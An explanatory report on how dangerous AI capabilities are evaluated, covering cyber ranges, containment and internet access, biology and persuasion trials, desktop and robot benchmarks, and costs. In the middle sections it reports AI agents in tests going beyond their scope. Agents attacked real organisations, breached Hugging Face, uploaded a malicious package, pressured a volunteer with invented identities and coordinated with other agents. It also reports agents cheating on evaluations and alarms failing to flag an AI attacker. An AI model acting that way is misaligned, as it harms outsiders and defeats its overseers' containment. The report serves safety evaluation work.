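Estimates of the cost of a run have varied widely. In April, the writer Drew Breunig estimated that an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $12,500, or $125,000 for ten. Crosley explains that Breunig priced the full token budget at the rate for text a model writes, which is much higher than the rate for text it reads.

In July, AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. None of those models finished the range. Crosley estimates that a run by Mythos Preview would cost a few hundred dollars, because its price per token was five times that of Opus.

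A larger token budget could still raise the scores, so testers set the limit on a run partly by cost. In separate work on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If that pattern holds here, going from 100 to 200 million tokens would help about as much as going from 50 to 100 million did, but the extra tokens would cost twice as much.

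### What the ranges still lack

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also planted a route to the goal. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

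Zero Energy removed some of these weaknesses. The network has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. It has no planted attack route, so the agents had to do original security research. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

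Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Scoring is harder without a planted route. On The Last Ones, evaluators know the 32 steps in advance, so they can count how many an agent completes. Zero Energy has no such list, so someone has to read the transcript of a failed run to judge how close the agent came.

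Zero Energy also differs from most real networks. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now manage user identities through cloud services. It has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. Its software lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. Some of these differences could make the range easier than a real network, but the lack of old systems probably makes it harder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

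The most important thing missing from these networks is people who respond to an attack. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy still has no human or AI responders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which draws on the American think tank's own tests, also calls for environments with active defenders.

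Human defenders would be expensive because a security team would have to keep watch for nearly two days in a typical run by GPT-6 Astra, and evaluators need many runs. AI defenders would cost less, but the result would then depend on how good they were.

The closest thing to a test against real defences is an exercise AISI ran in July 2026. According to Crosley, AISI's engineers let a frontier model attack a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced monitor flagged some of it as abnormal. This was a single exercise in which no staff tried to stop the agent, so it shows that simple alarms can miss an AI attacker but not how an attack would end if a security team responded.

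### Why realism conflicts with containment

Containment means stopping an agent's actions in a test from reaching real systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three ways to isolate an agent: limiting the tools it may use, preventing it from taking over the computer that hosts the test, and controlling what it reaches over the network.

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a program that sends the model's commands into a sandbox and returns the output. The sandbox is an isolated environment, and Inspect itself stays outside it. Evaluators can use containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for dangerous ones, because virtual machines isolate the agent more strongly. The virtual machines that make a range realistic therefore also help contain the agent.

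An agent can learn about its surroundings even when its host is isolated. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

Realism and containment conflict most over internet access. Human attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up newly published flaws, so a model tested without it may fail at something it could do in practice. But internet access also connects the model to computers outside the test, when evaluators have told it to hack and may have switched off its safeguards.

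### How tested agents reached real organisations

In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations. The causes differed, and so do the lessons for evaluators.

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated in the July test that ended in the Hugging Face breach. Paubox, an email company that covers security incidents, reports that the models were taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with some of their safeguards reduced. They gained internet access and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Such a breach can also spoil a test's result, since it can give the models inside information about the test. AISI reported in the same month that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

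Anthropic has disclosed four incidents. Crosley reports that they happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude models to the open internet while they were running without their release safeguards. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and in one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

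AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted an existing cyber range and a new one. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

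In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The failures were in AISI's planning and supervision; no agent broke out of its sandbox. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security systems detected unusual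 data leaving the network.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two criticisms. Some observers thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face breach. Others objected to calling the agents "rogue", since evaluators had told them to hack and should not have been surprised when they did.

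The criticism of AISI's internet access is largely right, and AISI has accepted much of it. The objection to the word "rogue" is partly fair, because the agents were pursuing the goal that AISI had set. But they targeted people who were not part of the test, and some did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain their behavior.

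### What evaluators stopped and changed

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the first alert. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and, according to Crosley, turned off internet access for all hacking tests that used agents. AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation work could resume.

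By then AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and revised how it designs the tests and their environments. In its earlier incident report, AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It also promised extra checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

The pause lasted through most of August and September, when OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Poor containment can therefore leave governments without independent tests just when a more dangerous model arrives.

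In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in several third-party evaluations, including AISI's. All of these evaluations involved the public internet and reduced safeguards. OpenAI called for better shared standards for test environments.

### Four ways to handle the internet

The safest arrangement is a sealed network with no outside connection. AISI used one for Zero Energy, and Mathur reports that the internet was off in every run. A sealed network is also the cheapest to supervise, although engineers have to install any tools and documents the agent might need in advance. It is less realistic mainly because the agent can't look anything up, so the agent may fail only because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could download in seconds.

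A sealed network can also contain a simulated internet, with imitation websites, software repositories and perhaps people. This lets evaluators see what an agent would do to outsiders without putting any at risk. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking filters off, carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust.

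The simulated internet takes the most work to build, and it is always much smaller than the real one. An agent may search for a page that nobody thought to include, or notice that every site looks strangely empty. AISI said that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation might have caused some of its behaviour, but AISI could not rule out that Astra would behave the same way in real conditions.

An approved list lets the agent reach certain real sites and blocks everything else. The agent gets current documentation and real tools, but it can't look for useful material on sites the evaluators didn't anticipate. Someone also has to write the list for each test and keep it up to date. A harder problem is that many useful sites let visitors publish. GitHub, for example, is one of the main sources of open-source software, but it is also where much of the unauthorised activity in AISI's test took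 place. Evaluators therefore need to control what an agent does on an approved site, for instance by letting it download files but not post.

Live access with monitoring comes closest to what a human attacker has, but it requires the most supervision. The monitor has to recognise and stop any harmful action before it takes effect, at any hour of a run that may last days. An action the monitor misses harms people who never agreed to take part.

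Live access can also corrupt the results. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Their runs were no longer independent, so counting successes would have overstated what a single agent could do from a fresh start. In RAND's tests, one model similarly saved time and money by building on another model's progress in the same target system.

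For most hacking tests, it is best to start with a well-stocked sealed network. If the agent succeeds there, evaluators have their answer without putting anyone at risk. If it fails and they suspect it lacked information, they can add that information or allow a narrow connection to it. Full internet access is hard to justify unless the test is about how an agent uses the internet, and even then a simulation may be enough. No arrangement is completely secure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

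## Tests that need laboratories, people, screens or machines

A hacking agent can do its whole job through a command line, so a simulated network can reproduce most of what determines whether it succeeds. Other dangerous capabilities depend on things outside any network. Someone growing cells has to notice when they look unhealthy and handle them without contaminating them. A fraudster needs another person to believe a story and send money. An agent operating a desktop or a robot has to cope with a window or an object that moves while it is deciding what to do. Written answers can't test these skills, so evaluators need a laboratory, live participants, a working screen or a machine.

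### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the main evidence comes from an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The few earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, ran for a short time, or both. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had proposed the much more ambitious trial with $50,000 for each participant.

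The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment.

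The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

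The five surrogate tasks were harmless but required the same skills as dangerous work. The researchers used materials that don't cause disease and designed the tasks so that their products didn't fit together, so someone who finished all five had still not made anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication.

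Surrogates make such a trial possible, but they also make it weaker evidence about the real danger. The novices didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so their work was easier than the real thing. But they could work only in four-hour sessions, couldn't ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. Since some of these differences helped the novices and others hindered them, a low success rate doesn't show that a novice couldn't do the real work.

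### What the numbers permit

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of those without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to say much about the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks proved much harder. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed an effect that would worry a biosecurity official.

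Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). A figure below 1 would mean that AI access reduces the chance of success. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it deserves some caution.

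The same statistical model estimates a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task but only a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three core tasks. If the gains multiplied independently across the three tasks, the total would be about 2.9-fold. The interval around the 1.32 estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that range gives about 5 to 16 successes per 100 novices.

Even this wide interval excludes very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The results of the present trial make a fivefold effect very unlikely for mid-2025 models and novices like its participants, but a twofold effect remains quite possible.

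AI also appeared to help participants make partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so it could be due to chance.

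### Why high written scores didn't carry over

Models of the same generation did very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

AI also helps novices much more with written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. On a test of long-form virology answers, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

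Some of a model's ability seems to be lost when a novice has to ask the questions and judge the answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The scores come from different studies and models, so they don't show how much is lost.

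A common explanation for the weak laboratory result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or by watching someone else. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts, found a simpler problem: the models often gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them, while a 2026 model got both right.

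Better advice would make little difference if poor manual skills were the main obstacle, but a newer model could help a novice considerably more if bad advice was a large part of the problem. The trial therefore probably understates the uplift from current models, though only another trial could show by how much.

The delay before publication makes this worse. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. The models changed even during the trial, as participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. When officials could first read the paper, the models it tested were at least six months old. The result was useful evidence of what written scores had failed to predict, but weak evidence that the models then on sale were safe.

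Novices are also only one group of possible users. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. The experiment tested the model's own ideas, so it provides little evidence about whether a beginner could carry them out. But it suggests that a model could help a skilled biologist well before it could guide a novice.

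Hong and colleagues received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. According to the researchers, funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 paid hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have come to about $450,000, not counting staff, equipment or laboratory space.

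### A persuasion test with real people and real money

A grader can rate an argument, but only trying it on people shows whether it changes their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and then rated it again. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

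The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters. The table shows how many more points of agreement the AI models gained than each group.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
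| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

Speed explains much of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its lead may not carry over to phone calls or meetings. The chat software may also have added to the lead, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

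In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is the basis for the paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more certain.

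Donating to charity is also a surrogate for harmful acts, such as sending money to a fraudster, that no ethics committee would let researchers bring about. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving up savings, and participants had little reason to be suspicious of a famous charity. The experiment measures a skill that a fraudster would need, but not how often a fraud would work.

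The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision. This is more reassuring about political campaigns than about fraud, because a fraud victim only has to pay once.

An Oxford ethics committee and an internal board at AISI, which funded the work, approved the research. Other researchers can check the statistics, but AISI doesn't share most of the conversation transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

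### Tests on a working desktop

An agent that could use any program on a computer could commit fraud or steal data without a specially built tool. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests this general skill on harmless work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

Each task starts on a virtual computer that contains a fictional person's files, messages and accounts. The designers also built 31 imitation websites, including an email service and a bank. Unlike live sites, these don't change between runs.

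In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in the email account, compares them with bank charges and fills in the form. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working. If information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user, which is an AI model with a limited set of facts.

At the end of each task, a program compares the state of the files and websites with a list of checkpoints, an average of about 27 per task. AI judges score the items that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits the situation. These items account for 11.5% of the total score. A task counts as fully complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, but the partial score gives credit for each one passed.

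In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. Long tasks produce this kind of gap because even an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 25% of the time. On the tasks it didn't complete, Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the available credit.

The choice of score can change which model looks stronger. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). In a test of dangerous capabilities, the partial score is better for harms such as data theft, where copying half of a customer database already does damage, and the completion rate is better for harms such as fraudulent transfers, where an agent that enters the wrong account number steals nothing.

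Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls and about $72 per task, so one pass through the benchmark costs roughly $7,800. GPT-5.5 averaged 150 calls and about $25.50 per task, or $2,750 for a full pass.

Evaluators can borrow the benchmark's methods, especially the imitation websites, the changes midway through a task and the detailed checkpoints, but none of these scores measures danger. The benchmark also checks for harmful side effects on some tasks. One agent, for instance, uploaded a project that still contained a secret access key. The researchers also examined some tasks to see whether agents bypassed the visible interface, and found that they did in about a third of them. Designers testing whether an agent can operate a program therefore have to check that it didn't just edit the underlying data.

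Other teams can download the same environment, but their scores may not be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same release of the tasks, virtual computer and websites, but gave its agent a separate command-line tool. It also used one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, the judge and the simulated user, while the original team had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the simulated user.

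### Tests with robots and simulators

A robot's test result depends on whether its gripper closes on the object, which no one can tell from reading its control program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which AI models write programs for robots and other machines. The basic unit of testing is an episode, a single attempt that runs from a starting position until the robot finishes or runs out of time.

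Simulated episodes can be cheap. One system rebuilds a real task in a simulator for an average of $21 in model fees and produces each further episode for $0.80, so 100 episodes cost about $100 in total. But model fees can be a small part of the total cost. A full run of Eurekaverse, which generates obstacle courses to train four-legged robots, costs about $15 in model calls but also needs about 24 hours on eight graphics processors to train the robots' control software.

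Trials on real robots are slower than simulated ones, so researchers run few of them. In one study, researchers trained robot controllers in four different simulators and gave each controller ten real attempts at each of four tasks. Controllers from one simulator succeeded zero to two times per task, while those from the other three succeeded four to nine times. The same AI system can therefore look capable or incapable depending on the choice of simulator.

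The scoring can be wrong as well. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One benchmark counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. After the auditors made corrections, one method's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. AI judges that look at images aren't a reliable substitute. The best of 13 had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether a robot had succeeded, and guessing would score 0.5.

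Like the desktop tasks, these robot tests measure useful work such as moving objects around a kitchen. A test of whether an agent could sabotage industrial equipment could use the same approach, with many attempts in a simulator and a few on an isolated machine to check the simulator's accuracy. Testers would also need to audit the scorer before trusting a success or a failure.

### How the four kinds compare

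The laboratory trial and the persuasion study come closest to measuring danger but are the hardest to repeat. Participants are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory, so each new trial needs new people.

| Kind of test | Speed | Repeatability | Ethics approval | How soon results go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory trial** | Eight weeks of sessions and six more months to publication | Low, because it needs new novices and a laboratory | Required, along with biosafety checks | Possibly before publication |
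| **Live persuasion** | Minutes per conversation, but seven months for all four experiments | Moderate, because participants are easy to recruit but experts are not | Required | Within months for exact scores |
| **Desktop** | Hours per task, with many tasks running at once | High if the tools, judge and simulated user stay the same | Usually unnecessary, because the user is simulated | Within months, but a rerun is quick |
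| **Robot or simulator** | Minutes to a day in simulation, longer on real machines | High in simulation and lower on real machines | Usually unnecessary unless people take part | Within months, but simulations are quick to rerun |

How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on what the test found. An AI model has already out-persuaded expert debaters in text, and stronger models won't undo that. A finding that AI gave novices little help is much less durable, because the next model might give better advice.

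Evaluators can update part of a laboratory result without repeating the trial by checking new models' advice on the same tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. Another trial can probably wait if the advice is still wrong, but if it has become reliable, evaluators need to test whether new novices can use it.

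## What an evaluation costs

Dangerous capability tests cost a lot to set up and less to run on each new model. For example, checking a new model's advice on a laboratory task from an earlier test is cheap because someone has already paid for the laboratory, the novices and the grading. The table divides these tests into seven kinds.

| Cost | What it pays for | When evaluators pay it |
|---|---|---|
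| **Design and construction** | Tasks, machines, scoring rules and special inputs such as undisclosed software flaws | Once for each test |
| **Human baselines** | Skilled people who attempt the same tasks | Once, and again if a task changes |
| **Checking for broken tasks** | A search for faulty scoring, unclear instructions and shortcuts | Before first use, and again after a surprising result |
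| **Running the model** | Model fees, graphics processors and grading | At every test |
| **Repetition** | More attempts at the same tasks | At every test |
| **Containment** | A secure environment and people to watch it | Once to build it, then throughout every run |
| **Replacement** | New tasks | When models outgrow the test or learn its answers |

The average cost of testing one model is *F*/*M* + *nkr* + *s*, where *F* is the total one-time cost and *M* is the number of models tested before the test needs replacing. The test has *n* tasks, the model makes *k* attempts at each, each attempt costs *r*, and *s* is the cost of supervising the runs. If the one-time costs total $200,000, they add $10,000 per model for a test that lasts for 20 models and $50,000 for one that lasts for four.

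### Building the tasks

Writing a test task can take weeks, even when the task itself takes days to complete. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. To give partial credit, the team broke the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, with help from one of each paper's original authors. The criteria for a single paper took several weeks to write and review, and the team found it hard to train other people to write them well.

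Shorter tasks need less work. *AgentSynth* (2025) cites 3,000 hours of labour for the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of workplace jobs, or about 17 hours per task. At $50 an hour, the full 3,000 hours would cost $150,000. Graduate students often do this kind of work for half that rate or less.

Some hacking tests also need expensive inputs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Based on his estimate alone, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A flaw loses its value for this kind of test once someone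 publishes it.

Evaluators have cheaper options than buying flaws. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws, which are free but only suit models that haven't seen them in training. AISI didn't have to buy flaws for Zero Energy because it planted no attack route, but it risked building a test that no model could solve. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which would save money but require the kind of access that contributed to the incidents of summer 2026.

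### Paying people to do the same tasks

The human baselines for METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) took skilled people 2,529 hours over more than 800 attempts. Many of the tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. METR recorded people's screens and audio during these tasks to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. About 460 attempts at these tasks produced 286 usable successes.

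Suppose evaluators have 20 tasks of 40 hours each and hire three people for each task at $50 an hour, METR's minimum rate according to Lee. Each attempt costs $2,000, so the 60 attempts cost $120,000. But a failed attempt doesn't show how long the task takes. At METR's success rate, getting three successes per task would take an average of 96.5 attempts in total and cost about $193,000.

The real cost could be lower, because people who give up early don't work the full 40 hours. It could also be higher, because Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on longer tasks were often below 50%. At 50%, the same baselines would cost $240,000. Pay makes a larger difference, since all these figures would triple at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work in a later study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

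Specialised tasks also need more preparation. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compared the systems with 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The project paid each researcher to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the task.

Choosing the wrong people can make a baseline misleading. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that matches the contractors may therefore be much less capable than the staff, even though both groups are skilled.

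Evaluators can avoid much of the expense by estimating how long a task takes instead of measuring it. In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. It used estimates for the other 26.

Those estimates can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that nobody completed under METR's baseline conditions. METR's estimate relied mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they reported honestly, but METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Removing all the estimated tasks barely changed the contributor's reconstruction of METR's overall trend, but models at the time rarely solved the hardest tasks. Errors in the estimates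 for long tasks matter more now that models can solve them.

A METR researcher replied to the contributor that baselines had already cost more than $150,000, not counting payments for new tasks or the systems used to collect the baselines. Good new tasks were so expensive that the team had made only as many as it needed to keep the uncertainty acceptable.

### What happens when the tasks get longer

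METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If the horizon keeps growing, tests will need longer tasks to find the model's limit, and the cost of human baselines will rise in proportion to task length.

In the illustrative example, each extra hour of task length adds $3,000 to the cost of three attempts at all 20 tasks. The table shows what the baselines would cost a year later if task length grew as fast as the models' time horizons. It uses three doubling times for those horizons, which METR reported in January 2026 for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024.

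| Doubling time | Task length after a year | Three attempts per task | Three successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 145 hours | $440,000 | $700,000 |
| 131 days | 276 hours | $830,000 | $1.3 million |
| 89 days | 686 hours | $2.1 million | $3.3 million |

A 686-hour task would also take one person 17 weeks of full-time work. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they would be about two and a half times as long by the time that person finished. Recruiting would be difficult too. Lee estimates that even a 160-hour baseline would cost at least $8,000 and points out that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Timing people on the longest tasks will therefore probably become impractical before evaluators run out of money for it.

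### Finding the broken tasks

A faulty task can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, and evaluators may not notice until they have paid for the runs. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, it also removed or revised 40% of the original tasks (15 removed, 53 revised). Some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let a model earn a high score without doing the work. Thirteen of the revisions changed only the estimate of how long the task takes people.

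*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton-led project that runs many AI agents on the same tests. For TAU-bench, a customer-service test, the project used an agent from the test's official files. The agent's instructions contained real examples from the test, which made its scores invalid. The researchers discovered this after they had paid for the runs, when they had an AI model read the logs.

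Faulty scoring rules can pass an agent that does nothing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one test. Running a do-nothing agent is an inexpensive way to catch these faults. Having a person complete the task costs more, but it also shows that the task is possible.

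### What one run costs

Running costs vary widely between tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long command-line tasks, and *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) tests agents that control simulated robots. In the METR study that The Decoder covered, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model.

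The table gives the total cost of each test, where available, and the average cost per run. None of these tests measures dangerous capabilities directly, but agents use models and computers in much the same way in tests that do.

| Test | What the total covers | Total | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 runs with nine models | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
| *Toward Agentic Robotics* | More than 55,000 runs | More than $120,000, plus processors | About $2.20, plus processors |
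| *AutoformBench* | 3,069 runs with nine models | $125,606 | $41 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | Not applicable | Not applicable | $48 |
| PaperBench | One agent on 20 papers | About $9,500 | About $475 |
| METR's training task | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to $10,000 |

In PaperBench, a 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 on one paper cost $400 in model fees, and grading by an AI judge cost another $66. The total for all 20 papers is $9,320, or about $9,500 with graphics processors included, according to the Hugging Face article. The robot study also used more than 28,000 hours on H100 processors, which would add about $70,000 at the article's rate of $2.50 an hour.

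Failed runs account for much of the spending. In *AutoformBench*, they made up 61.8% of the cost and averaged $57 each, about twice as much as successful runs. The 59 tasks that no model solved accounted for almost a quarter of the total. Most of the spending in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* also went on unsolved tasks. Ending hopeless runs early would save money, but the failures would then be weaker evidence that a model can't do the task.

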